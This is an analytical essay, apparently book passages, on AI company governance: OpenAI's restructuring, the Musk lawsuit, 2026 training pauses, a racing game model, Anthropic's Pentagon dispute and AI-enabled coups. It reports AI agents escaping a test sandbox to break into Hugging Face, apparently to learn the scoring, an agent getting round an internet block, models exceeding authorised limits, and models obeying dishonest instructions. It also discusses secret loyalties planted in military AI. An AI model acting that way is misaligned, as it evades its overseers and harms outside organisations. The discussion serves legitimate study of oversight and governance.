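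The board may have been wrong to dismiss Altman. A law firm that OpenAI hired to review the dismissal concluded that his conduct had not required it. The directors never fully explained their decision, so safety may not have been their reason. Others have supported their complaint about his honesty. Engadget's *The jury in the OpenAI case has ruled against Elon Musk* describes testimony by Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, that Altman would say one thing to one person and the opposite to another. Altman told the court that he was honest. In Axios' *Where OpenAI's for-profit switcheroo leaves Sam Altman* (2025), Robert Weissman of the campaign group Public Citizen accused OpenAI of leading the industry in putting safety second since the dismissal.

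### What replaced the cap

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to free its business from the nonprofit's control. The attorneys general of Delaware and California objected, and the final arrangement of October 2025 was a compromise. The business became a public benefit corporation, which must pursue a stated public purpose as well as profit, and it no longer caps investors' returns. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, still appoints the business's directors.

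In a letter that OpenAI published in May 2025, Altman explained that the cap on investors' profits had made sense when one company might dominate AGI, but not in a world of "many great AGI companies". This reason is puzzling, because if competition keeps profits modest, no investor will reach the cap and it does no harm. Investors should mind it mainly if they think profits could be enormous. Altman's better argument was that the structure was too complicated. Whatever the profits turn out to be, an investor may not want shares whose limits differ from one owner to the next, and Fortune (2025) reported that Altman thought OpenAI needed more capital to meet demand.

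In place of the excess profits, the foundation received 26 per cent of the company, a stake then worth about $130 billion. Microsoft received 27 per cent. Nobody outside OpenAI can say exactly how good this exchange was for the public, because OpenAI has not disclosed the caps it had agreed with its investors. Suppose that the caps added up to $1 trillion.

| Total the company eventually pays out | Nonprofit's share under the cap | Foundation's share at 26 per cent |
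|---|---|---|
| $0.5 trillion | Nothing | $0.13 trillion |
| $1 trillion | Nothing | $0.26 trillion |
| $1.35 trillion | $0.35 trillion | $0.35 trillion |
| $10 trillion | $9 trillion | $2.6 trillion |

The new arrangement is better for the public if OpenAI becomes an ordinary giant company, and far worse if it transforms the economy, the outcome the cap was meant for. The table leaves out a small stake that the nonprofit held before, and the foundation's right to extra shares if their value rises at least tenfold within 15 years. *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), by the critics' group Not For Private Gain, points out that OpenAI has not disclosed how many shares that would be. The group also worries that the deadline gives the foundation a reason to prefer speed to caution.

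OpenAI's chairman, Taylor (2025), defends the exchange in *Built to benefit everyone*. He writes that the foundation now has a way to get major resources before AGI arrives, and has committed $25 billion to curing diseases and protecting society from AI's risks. Under the cap, the nonprofit might have waited decades for money, or never received any.

The attorneys general concentrated on safety. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits, when deciding safety and security questions. A committee of the foundation can block a model's release even when OpenAI's own risk limits would allow it. Not For Private Gain welcomes these conditions but notes that almost the same people sit on both boards, so the directors mostly supervise themselves.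 Holders of two thirds of the shares can also remove directors, though no more than a third of them per year.

OpenAI gave up more control over AGI than over safety. Previously, the nonprofit was to govern AGI, and Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology excluded it. Fortune (2025) reports that under the new agreement, Microsoft keeps its access until 2032, and that this access includes AGI.

### Who can enforce a promise to humanity

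Musk sued in 2024, claiming that Altman and Brockman had enriched themselves by taking over a charity. He wanted up to $150 billion in damages, Altman's removal and a reversal of the restructuring, according to The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*. OpenAI called the case an attempt to sabotage a competitor of xAI, the AI company Musk had founded in 2023. Its lawyers also argued that Musk himself had wanted OpenAI to be for-profit.

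On 18 May 2026 an advisory jury in Oakland took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late. Michigan Public (2026) reports that the judge agreed and dismissed his claims. Musk had three years to bring his claim about the charity and two years to bring his claim about enrichment. Because he missed these deadlines, the jury did not decide whether OpenAI had broken its promise. Musk announced an appeal, and SFist's *Federal Jury and Judge Side With OpenAI, Dismissing Elon Musk's Case* (2026) noted that a competition law claim was still open.

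Most of the people to whom OpenAI made its promise could not have sued. Under Delaware law, the state's attorney general represents a charity's beneficiaries, which for OpenAI means everyone on earth. She is elected by the voters of a state with about a million people. She and California's attorney general won real concessions, but someone in Kenya or Indonesia who thinks they settled for too little cannot vote them out.

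### Pauses in 2026

Promises to hold back were first seriously tested in 2026. In July, OpenAI was measuring how well its AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) could attack computer systems. The agents got out of the test and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI, reported in August that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents had taken part, apparently to find out how the test was scored.

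OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. It started to release its new model, GPT-6 Astra, six days after that run began. In September an agent in training got round a block on its internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI then paused training and other work in which its most capable models use tools, and said it would resume training only once it was confident of additional safeguards. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in tests.

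Shelving a model that customers would have paid for is better evidence of concern for others than an email about the moral high ground. But a company that cared only about itself would also want to prevent another attack on a company, because such attacks bring lawsuits and investigations. OpenAI's competitors had similar trouble. Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, disclosed in July that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests, and it paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

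Anthropic had earlier weakened its own promise to hold back. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, had committed it to pause if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. The company dropped this pledge in February 2026, and Semafor reported that it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic can argue that a pause by one company achieves little if less careful companies carry on. Critics can reply that the pledge was needed because competition would foreseeably tempt the company to break it. Altman had also cited competition when OpenAI dropped its cap.

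In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for companies to slow down together. His essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* proposed placing external evaluators inside AI companies, coordination across the industry and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else, and Altman promised to match that commitment. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, although Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety concerns.

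### Why leaders accept a risk to everyone

The leaders of these companies have described the danger themselves. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis signed a statement in 2023 that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Amodei told an Axios conference in September 2025 that he saw a 25 per cent chance of things going "really, really badly". In 2024, Musk put the chance of AI ending humanity at about 10 or 20 per cent. Altman has given no such figure, but said in 2023 that the worst case was "lights out for all of us".

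A columnist in Daily Maverick quotes the technology critic Tristan Harris, who claims that top AI leaders privately expect an 80 per cent chance of utopia and a 20 per cent chance that everyone dies, and are willing to take that bet. This is hearsay, since Harris names nobody and others can't check what he heard. The leaders' public statements are close to his figures, so his account mainly adds the claim that they are willing to take the bet. They would probably describe their choice differently.

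Ordinary selfishness is a poor explanation for taking such a bet. If a leader's decision to continue raises the chance of extinction by one percentage point, the expected loss is 80 million of the world's eight billion people. Even with the *w* of 0.001 from the example of bombing a city, he would count that as far worse than his own death. So a leader who continues must care almost nothing about strangers, fail to feel numbers that large, or believe that stopping would not reduce the risk. Nearly all of them claim that stopping would not reduce it. Altman's reason for founding OpenAI was that AI was coming anyway and that someone other than Google should build it.

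That belief can produce a race even between two leaders who care about everyone equally. Suppose each can race or wait for safety work. Each leader scores the future at 0 if there is a catastrophe. If there isn't, he scores it at 100 if his own company leads and 75 if the rival leads, because he thinks the rival would use AI less well. The chance of catastrophe is 5 per cent if both wait, 10 per cent if one races and 20 per cent if both do. A company that races alone is sure to lead, and otherwise each has an even chance. If both wait, for instance, each leader expects a score of 0.95 × (100 + 75) / 2, or about 83.

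| | B waits | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | A expects 83, B expects 83 | A expects 67.5, B expects 90 |
| A races | A expects 90, B expects 67.5 | A expects 70, B expects 70 |

A does better by racing whether B waits (90 against 83) or races (70 against 67.5). B reasons the same way, so both race, even though neither gives any weight to profit or fame. Each ends up with 70 instead of the 83 they could have had if both had waited, and the danger is four times as great.

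The result depends on how little the two leaders in the table trust each other. If each scored a future under the rival at 95 instead of 75, each would do better by waiting, whatever the other did. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman reached a similar conclusion in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), using a more general model in which teams take more risks when they are more hostile to each other or when there are more of them. Each leader in the table thinks his own company would use AI better than the other's, and they can't both be right. People tend to believe such things about themselves, and Altman, Musk, Sutskever and Brockman all at some point started or shaped an AI company because they distrusted somebody else with AGI.

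The table also helps explain Anthropic's new policy. A caring leader whose company had a long lead would pause for safety work, because the company could still finish first. Without that lead, pausing would let a rival he trusts less finish first.

### What conduct would reveal

A leader who is indifferent to others would race too. Suppose he values leading at 100, coming second at 50, since he would still be alive and rich, and a catastrophe that kills everyone, including him, at 0. His expected score is higher if he races, whether his rival waits (90 for racing, 71 for waiting) or races (60 for racing, 45 for waiting). We therefore can't tell from a leader's decision to race whether he cares about others.

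Support for a slowdown also doesn't distinguish a caring leader from an indifferent one. If someone could make both companies wait, the caring leader would gain (83 instead of 70), but so would the indifferent one (71 instead of 60), because he doesn't want to die either. Amodei's call for a slowdown and Altman's agreement with it are welcome whatever their motives, but they show little about those motives.

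How leaders handle risks they can escape is better evidence of whether they care about other people. An indifferent leader would work hard to prevent extinction but neglect harms that fall only on others, such as lost jobs or attacks on other companies' computers. He would also use less of a secure lead for safety than a caring leader would, and break promises to share once nobody could punish him. Secure leads have been rare, so no company has faced that test for long.

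OpenAI may have set itself the best test in its 2018 charter, when it promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. Suppose that helping a rival who no longer needs to hurry brings the risk of catastrophe back down to 5 per cent. The caring leader then expects 71 from stepping aside, compared with 70 from a race. The indifferent leader would refuse, because he expects only 47.5 from stepping aside and 60 from a race.

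Even two caring leaders might fail this test, because each would much rather the other stepped aside. OpenAI retained the promise in 2025, when the attorneys general required its new company to adopt the charter. Not For Private Gain observes, however, that the promise is not in the company's certificate of incorporation, where it would be legally binding. OpenAI also judges for itself whether a rival is careful enough to deserve its help, and people who founded a company because they distrusted the others may never judge any rival careful enough.

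## The United States government's dispute with Anthropic over limits on its AI

Early in 2026 the American government demanded that Anthropic let the military use its Claude models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and weapons that choose and kill their targets without a human. The government then ordered its agencies to stop using Claude and told military contractors to stop doing business with the company. The government and Anthropic were still in court over the dispute in December.

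### The two exceptions

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, awarded Anthropic a contract worth up to $200 million. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon told Anthropic that autumn to remove all its restrictions on military use, and Anthropic agreed to drop all but two.

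In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) objected to mass domestic surveillance because he considered it incompatible with democratic values. He thought some of it was legal only because the law had not caught up with AI. For example, the government can buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. He objected to fully autonomous weapons mostly because current AI is too unreliable to control them, but wrote that they might one day prove critical to national defence.

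These limits are narrower than a general concern for other people would suggest. Amodei supports lawful foreign intelligence work, so the first exception does not protect foreigners whom American agencies want to watch. His objection to autonomous weapons would weaken as AI became more reliable, although he also wanted proper oversight of them.

Sean Parnell, a Pentagon spokesman, said that the military had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons that operate without human involvement, DW reported. But the Pentagon didn't want to need a company's permission in doubtful cases. Emil Michael, the official who negotiated with Amodei, later told the court that Anthropic, at a meeting in December 2025, had expected officials to call it in real time for an exception. Anthropic did not trust the Pentagon's wording. According to Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei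 a liar with a God complex* (2026), it complained that the latest offer contained legal language that would let the military ignore the safeguards "at will".

### The ultimatum and the ban

On 24 February the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, met Amodei and gave him three days to accept "all lawful uses". Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns understandable but said that other suppliers had never raised them. If Anthropic refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, a label meant for companies that might sabotage military systems. Or he might use the Defense Production Act, a law for emergencies, to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei pointed out that the first threat treated Claude as a danger to national security and the second as essential to it. He refused on 26 February.

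The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, but gave the Pentagon and others up to six months to phase them out. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic", even for civilian purposes. The Treasury, the State Department and other agencies began ending their use of Claude within days.

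OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours. Altman said the agreement upheld the same two principles, including human responsibility for the use of force. Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater" in a memo to his staff that soon leaked. Some OpenAI and Google employees filed a court brief supporting Anthropic in their personal capacities. So did technology trade associations, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. No other leading AI company is known to have turned down Pentagon work in protest.

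### Two courts and two laws

Hegseth had used two laws against Anthropic, so the company sued in two courts. In August Judge Rita Lin, in California, ruled for Anthropic and blocked Trump's order, Hegseth's boycott and the designation under the first law. She found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising official policy, and that nothing suggested the company would sabotage its own model. A few days before the ban, Hegseth had threatened to treat Claude as essential. The day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal.

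In September the D.C. Circuit appeals court upheld the designation under the second law by two votes to one. Its ruling, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), held that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions. This law covers "any person" who might manipulate a product to disrupt its use, while the law in Lin's case concerns sabotage by an "adversary". Judge Gregory Katsas reasoned that Anthropic manipulates Claude whenever it trains Claude to refuse a task. He did not doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", as RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) quotes him, but he thought intentions made no difference. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought this law also required malice, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under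 FASCSA* (2026).

The judges also read the same events differently. Katsas noted that Claude had refused tasks from government users, and that a dispute had arisen over whether Anthropic's terms allowed its use in a military operation abroad. Media reports in the court file identified the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Lin's account makes both episodes sound minor. The refusals she describes came from the ordinary commercial version of Claude that a public health agency was using, and Anthropic helped fix the problem. The dispute over the operation came from one executive's comment to a contractor, and Amodei told the Pentagon he had no objection.

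In October Anthropic asked all the judges of the Washington court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November, and by early December there was no news of a decision. Morse thinks the court will probably agree to rehear the case (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). Until then the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its contracts, but Lin's order still prevents the wider boycott.

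The government was still interested in Anthropic's technology. In the spring, the National Security Agency reportedly began using Mythos, a model that is good at finding weaknesses in software. Anthropic survived the ban and sold its shares to the public on 19 November at a valuation of almost $2 trillion. The next day, Michael again called Anthropic a supply chain risk on television, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He said that Anthropic did not let the military use Claude for weapons development, but RedState's summary of the case lists this among the uses Anthropic allowed.

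### Who should decide what is lawful

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize a veto over military operations, and said such decisions belonged to the president and the American people, "not unelected tech executives". This is a serious argument, especially for anyone who worries about a few people controlling AI. Voters can remove a president but not Amodei. If one company's leaders could decide which lawful operations went ahead, they would have a power over foreign policy that nobody gave them. Katsas, quoted in Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), added a practical worry that an overly constrained model might shut down unexpectedly and make an important operation fail.

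Amodei accepts that the Pentagon makes military decisions and can choose other suppliers, and he offered to help it switch. He argues that a company can decline to sell its product for a particular purpose, which leaves the government free to buy elsewhere. Lin agreed that the Pentagon could pick any supplier, but said that a boycott by every military contractor went far beyond that.

The word "lawful" also protects people less than it seems to. Government lawyers usually decide first whether a secret programme is legal, and a court may not hear about it for years. Congress could settle the matter by voting to ban or permit both uses. Without such a vote, leaving the decision to elected officials means, in practice, leaving it to the president and his appointees.

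Anthropic's refusal is better evidence of concern for others than a company's decision to race or slow down, because mass surveillance would mostly harm people outside the company. Amodei also knew about the threats when he refused, and the company later told Lin that they could reduce its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars. But Anthropic attracts staff and customers partly through its reputation for caution, which it had already put at risk that month by dropping its pledge to pause, so giving in publicly could have hurt the company more than refusing.

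The government's conduct is also hard to interpret. Lin concluded that officials wanted to make a public example of Anthropic for its "arrogance", which sounds like a dominance motive. But an official without that motive might also punish one supplier harshly to discourage others from setting limits.

### When soldiers refuse

The dispute matters beyond one contract because AI that replaced soldiers, clerks and prison guards might obey orders that those people could refuse, such as orders to clear a square, draw up lists of opponents or keep people in prison.

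On Monday 9 October 1989, about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig against the communist government of East Germany. Thousands of police, soldiers and factory militiamen were waiting, and the city's hospitals had prepared for casualties. The historian Mary Elise Sarotte reconstructs the evening in *The Collapse* (2014). The crowd was much larger than the authorities had expected. Some militiamen had stayed home, and three local party officials joined the conductor Kurt Masur in a public appeal for calm. Helmut Hackenberg, who was in charge of the local party that day, telephoned Berlin for instructions. Egon Krenz, a senior member of the national leadership, promised to call back. He still had not called when the marchers had almost reached the security forces, so Hackenberg ordered his men to hold back unless attacked. Krenz eventually called to approve. The country's leader fell from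 power nine days later, and the Berlin Wall opened on 9 November.

Hackenberg had to make a decision that nobody above him wanted to make, knowing that some of his men might not follow him if he chose violence. He did not disobey a clear order to shoot. The size of the crowd also mattered, as did the fact that Soviet troops in East Germany stayed in their barracks.

The Chinese army had obeyed its leaders four months earlier. In May 1989 protesters in Beijing surrounded army trucks and argued with the soldiers, who withdrew. General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops, the 38th Army, into the city, and a military court later sentenced him to five years in prison. But the leadership found other officers to command his men and brought in units from distant parts of the country. On the night of 3 June soldiers, including those of the 38th Army, shot their way through the crowds to Tiananmen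 Square. They killed at least hundreds of people, and some estimates are in the thousands.

Xu's refusal did not save the protesters because his superiors could replace him. Refusal seems to protect people when many refuse at once, or when someone hesitates and nobody else can take over at that moment. For example, suppose an order needs 20 officials whom a ruler cannot replace in time, and each independently has a 10 per cent chance of refusing. The chance that all of them obey is 0.9²⁰, or about 12 per cent, but refusals would matter little if the ruler could replace anyone who refused.

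### Asking a machine to cheat

Whether AI would refuse such orders depends on how companies train it. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis and colleagues, Nature, 2025) reports 13 studies, with more than 8,000 participants, on how readily AI follows dishonest orders and how people behave when it acts for them. In the main task, participants reported die rolls and earned more for higher numbers, so they could make money by lying.

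When people reported the die rolls themselves, about 95 per cent were honest. Others had to delegate the reporting to a machine. About 75 per cent were honest when they had to write explicit rules for it, such as "if the die shows 2, report 6", but only 12 to 16 per cent were honest when they just had to set a dial somewhere between accuracy and profit. Most of them seem to have been willing to gain from a lie as long as they didn't have to spell it out.

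Leopold's officials in the Congo had similarly vague orders to raise revenue, so a person can avoid thinking about the result of his orders even without AI. But AI would let him do this more often, and without relying on people who might object.

Köbis and colleagues also had people write instructions in ordinary language for either a human or an AI model. Participants did not consistently ask for more cheating from the machines than from humans. But the AI models were much more likely to comply when the instructions called for complete dishonesty. They did so about 93 per cent of the time in the die task, compared with 42 per cent for human agents, and about 61 per cent of the time in a task about reporting income for tax, compared with about 26 per cent. Warnings reduced the models' cheating. An explicit ban on the specific kind of cheating worked best, but even that usually did not stop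 it completely.

The experiments show that ordinary people behave worse when they can delegate vaguely, and that human agents were a more reliable obstacle to dishonesty than the models tested. They don't show that powerful people are unusually dishonest, because the participants had no power over anyone. The dishonest ones took small sums from a research budget, and someone who would do that might still be horrified by an order to fire on a crowd. Unlike Xu, the human agents didn't face prison if they refused, so real soldiers might obey more often. The models dated from 2024 or earlier. Companies train newer ones to refuse many harmful requests, and a model that helps someone lie about a die may still refuse to help kill people.

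### Seizing power with few accomplices

Coups have always needed the cooperation of other people. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought, argues that if AI replaced those people, a small group or even one person could seize power, including in an established democracy.

They name three ways this could become possible. First, a head of state or chief executive could openly replace staff with AI loyal to him personally. Second, someone who helps build the AI could give it a secret loyalty that survives after armies and ministries adopt it. Third, a few people could have sole access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at planning, persuasion, hacking or designing weapons. Any of these could support a military coup, a gradual removal of the checks on an elected leader, or a new force built outside the state. They point out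 that coups have succeeded with a few battalions, so disloyal machines would not have to make up the whole army.

Copies of the same model also either all refuse an order or all carry it out. In the earlier example, the order had a 12 per cent chance of going ahead with 20 independent officials. If copies of one model replaced them all, and the model had a 10 per cent chance of judging the order to be wrong, the order would have a 90 per cent chance of going ahead. But a model that reliably refused such orders would protect people better than the officials did, because nobody could frighten or bribe it.

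Davidson and colleagues want AI developers to publish rules that forbid their models to help with a coup, and to write similar limits into contracts with governments. Under their proposals, independent auditors would check models for secret loyalties, and strong security would prevent tampering. Developers would have to share their most dangerous capabilities with several bodies that can watch one another, and tell outsiders what their models can do. Armies would buy AI from several suppliers and require it to obey the law rather than any one person.

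One objection is that armies adopt technology slowly and will want to keep humans in charge of weapons, as Parnell said the Pentagon does. Keeping humans in charge would help only if a plotter had to win over many of them, which would not be the case if, for example, three officers commanded ten thousand armed drones.

A more difficult problem is that a machine that can refuse its government might refuse wrongly. It could mistake a lawful emergency for a coup, or an enemy could trick it into believing a coup was under way. Many researchers also fear AI that overrides human orders on its own judgement, so they would want any right to refuse kept very narrow. Requiring AI to obey the law is narrow enough, but it doesn't stop a leader who gets the law changed first. Whoever controls a model can also usually retrain it to stop refusing, so such rules are only as secure as the arrangements that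 prevent one person from changing them.

Anthropic's two exceptions were an early test of writing limits into government contracts, and the results are discouraging. The contract was the only safeguard, since Anthropic could neither see how the military used Claude nor stop it. A developer that wants a stronger safeguard has to train the model to refuse, which Katsas counted as manipulation. His court upheld the exclusion because Anthropic might stop Claude from doing things that the Pentagon "deems contractually authorized and necessary", as quoted in the Associated Press' *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026). If the ruling stands, the officials who judge what a contract authorises could include people planning a coup, even though no contract would authorise one.

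The proposal to buy from several suppliers would stop one company from planting a secret loyalty in the whole army, but it would also make a company that refuses as easy to replace as General Xu was.

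## One person in control of a superintelligence

Suppose one person controls a superintelligence that obeys all her orders. It grows the food, runs the factories and guards the borders. She needs nobody else's labour, taxes or consent. No rival has a comparable system, and nobody can remove her from power. She could also provide food, housing and medical care for everyone on earth without noticing the expense.

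Unlike Leopold, Qaboos and Truman, a ruler who controls a superintelligence does not need other people, so how she treats them depends only on what she wants and on how years of power change what she wants.

In August 2026, two writers on AI published opposing views on one person controlling a superintelligence, after exchanging and revising drafts for about a month. The optimist thinks most people would rule well if their power were completely secure. The pessimist expects such a ruler to treat everyone else badly, and would rather spread AI among many people. Neither likes either option, and both would prefer that nobody built a superintelligence, or that whoever did gave it moral values of its own. They compare the two options because they think the first powerful AI is fairly likely to be obedient and to belong to a small number of people.

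### One per cent of a hundred times as much

One argument for optimism is that if output grew a hundredfold, a ruler could keep 99 per cent of it and still leave everyone else with as much, in total, as the world produces today. If the world produces $120 trillion today and has eight billion people, dividing the remaining 1 per cent equally would give each person $15,000 a year, which is more than most people live on now.

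It is unclear who first made this small-share argument. A reply to *The default outcome for aligned AGI still looks pretty bad*, an essay about AI that serves only its creator, predicts that unless the people who control AI are sadists, they will probably provide for everyone, because the expense is negligible. The best-known version is the blogger Scott Alexander's *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership* (2026), which teased well-off people in Silicon Valley who feared ending up in a permanent underclass. Alexander wrote that even if a few AI owners took everything, the worst case for these people would be owning a moon in one of Dario Amodei's galaxies, because Amodei has pledged to give away 10 per cent of his wealth.

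Alexander later wrote in *Open Thread 415* that, for people to stay as well off as they are today, the rich would have to share 1 per cent of wealth after hundredfold growth. After millionfold growth, which he associates with settling the solar system, they would have to share 0.0001 per cent. He expects the rich to share enough, because Americans now give about 2 per cent of income to charity and redistribute 25 per cent through government.

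The 25 per cent is weak evidence about a ruler who has no voters, because the law forces American taxpayers to pay it. The 2 per cent is voluntary, but it is only twice what people would need after hundredfold growth, and much of it goes to the donors' own churches and universities. After millionfold growth it would be 20,000 times what people would need, so it would hardly matter that much of it went elsewhere. The argument is much stronger for growth on that scale. People also have to survive until the economy has grown, and Alexander warns that those who lose their work early may have a very bad time.

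He also points out that $25,000 in shares would become $2.5 million after hundredfold growth, so people with modest savings would not need charity. *On Owning Galaxies* objects that such forecasts assume property rights will survive. If a single ruler stands above the courts, shares are worth only what she allows. Charity doesn't depend on property rights, but she can stop it whenever she likes.

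Population growth could also shrink each person's share of the gift. The reply that called the expense negligible also raises the question of whether AI's owners would limit births or let the population grow until each person's share was tiny. At 2 per cent a year, a population grows a hundredfold in about 230 years. If the ruler's gift did not grow after that first hundredfold expansion of the economy, each person would then have a hundredth of today's average. To prevent this, she would have to give more or limit how many children people have.

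Even if the person in control shared wealth generously, everyone else would have no say in decisions. *Contra AI 2040 on Permanent Inequality* (2026) criticises a scenario that treats a permanent underclass, rich by today's standards, as tolerable in an otherwise wonderful future. In that scenario the wealthy gain control because people can sell their claims to parts of space, and the essay argues that someone has to choose to allow such sales. Alexander agrees that oligarchy and coups are serious dangers, but he considers them more a threat to freedom and democracy than to living standards.

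### The wish to stand above others

The pessimist accepts that most powerful people have some charity in them, but replies that they also have some wish to dominate others. If a slight concern for others is enough to make someone give everyone a moon, a slight wish to dominate may be enough to make them do something unpleasant on the same scale.

A simple formula can illustrate how the two motives compete. Let *s* be the share of output that the ruler gives to everyone else, and suppose that satisfaction rises with the logarithm of income, so that each doubling adds the same amount. She gets ln(1 − *s*) from what she keeps. She also puts a weight *w* on everyone else's welfare, ln(*s*), and a weight *d* on standing above them, which is the gap ln(1 − *s*) − ln(*s*). (Here *w* is her concern for all other people together, whereas earlier it was her concern for one person.) Her total satisfaction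 is

(1 + *d*) ln(1 − *s*) + (*w* − *d*) ln(*s*)

If she raises *s* slightly, she loses at the rate (1 + *d*) / (1 − *s*) and gains at the rate (*w* − *d*) / *s*. The best share for her is the one at which these are equal:

*s* = (*w* − *d*) / (1 + *w*)

This holds only if *w* is greater than *d*. If *d* is greater, every cut in other people's share makes her happier, so she reduces it towards zero. If the two are equal, she gives nothing because giving brings her no satisfaction.

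| The ruler | *w* | *d* | Share she gives | Others' income after 100-fold growth | After millionfold growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cares slightly, with no wish to stand above others | 0.01 | 0 | 0.99% | 0.99 times today's output | 9,900 times |
| Wants to stand above others almost as much as she cares | 0.01 | 0.009 | 0.099% | 0.099 times | 990 times |
| Wants to stand above others more than she cares | 0.01 | 0.02 | Towards zero | Towards nothing | Towards nothing |

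The first ruler behaves as the small-share argument predicts. The second lets everyone else's income fall by 90 per cent in a world that is a hundred times richer, although further growth would rescue his subjects. Growth would not help the third ruler's subjects, because the size of the economy does not appear in the formula. Someone with a *w* of 0.5 cares about others fifty times as much as these three rulers do, but she too would give nothing if her *d* were 0.6.

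So a positive *w* is not enough for the small-share argument to work; *w* must be greater than *d*. The evidence on whether it is greater is mixed. In Pikulina and Tergiman's experiment, some students declined to raise another person's payment even when it would have cost them nothing. On this formula, only someone whose *d* is at least as great as her *w* would decline. But the stakes were low, and these students may have been inattentive.

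The formula is probably too harsh in one respect, because it assumes that the pleasure of being above others never levels off. A ruler who gives everyone else 1 per cent already has about 800 billion times the income of the average person. Halving their share would raise that to 1.6 trillion times, but it's hard to believe she would enjoy the difference. If that pleasure levels off while her concern for others does not, even a ruler with a strong dominance motive would end up giving. She would also want other people to stay alive, because she can't enjoy being above others if there are none.

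But a desire to dominate may have little to do with income. Someone who wants obedience could make her subjects rich and still decide whom they marry and what they may say. The pessimist also doubts that even a generous ruler would give to the people who now exist. She could have her AI create beings who please her more, or choose a few favourites and discard everyone else. He compares ordinary people to Native Americans, whose labour the early United States did not need. The optimist answers that settlers wanted Native Americans' land, and that someone with a galaxy's resources to spare has no such reason to take anything.

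### Would secure power make people better?

The optimist claims that power corrupts mainly because people have to fight for it. Kings have had good reason to fear that whoever overthrew them would torture them and kill their children. They were also surrounded by people who lied to them. In the late 1950s, for example, a Soviet regional party chief promised Khrushchev that he would triple meat production, and met the target by slaughtering so many animals that output collapsed afterwards. Rulers and landowners have also hurt people because they wanted what those people had, as Leopold did. A secure ruler with an honest superintelligence would have none of these problems. The optimist thinks she would behave better and, over decades or centuries of safe reflection, become a better person.

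The first half of this is plausible. Fear, lies and greed did cause many of the worst abuses, and a ruler without them would probably start fewer wars and cause fewer famines by mistake. There is almost no evidence for the second half. The optimist relies partly on late Russian serfdom, where he thinks nobles were mostly greedy and only rarely sadistic, but he says everything he knows about the period comes from asking AI models. A direct test would give two groups the same power over others and tell only one of them that nobody could take it away. None of the experiments in the earlier sections did this. The closest are Yao's donation experiments, because an anonymous donor is in some ways like a ruler nobody can punish. In those experiments, people who felt powerful gave less than others when their names would stay secret.

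People who replied to the optimist raised two further difficulties. One is that comfort makes people complacent. People often improve because something has gone wrong, such as a failure at work or an argument with a friend who turns out to be right, and the ruler would never have to face either. One reader asked what would become of a three-year-old who got whatever he asked for and faced no challenge unless he requested one. The ruler could ask her AI to make her wiser, but she could just as easily ask for something more fun.

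The optimist replied that the person in control doesn't need to improve, because most people already wish others more good than ill and she only has to tell her AI to make their lives better. That may be true, but the optimist has then given up the claim that power improves people. The outcome now depends on whether her *w* exceeded her *d* when she took over.

The other difficulty is that people can be safe from violence and still worry constantly about what others think of them, as many in rich countries do. A ruler with the same worries might try to control what people say and believe about her. The optimist grants that this is a real motive, but expects it to do some good, since the easiest way to earn people's admiration is to give them what they want. He adds that she could instead have her AI make everyone think highly of her, which he says need not be very harmful in itself. Elsewhere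 he calls direct control of people's thinking pretty obviously evil. That seems the better judgement, because people who can't think badly of their ruler can't tell her when she is hurting them.

### How likely is a terrible ruler?

The optimist puts the chance of a very bad outcome under a single ruler at 1 to 10 per cent, and the chance of a good or very good one at 90 to 99 per cent. He says he is very uncertain.

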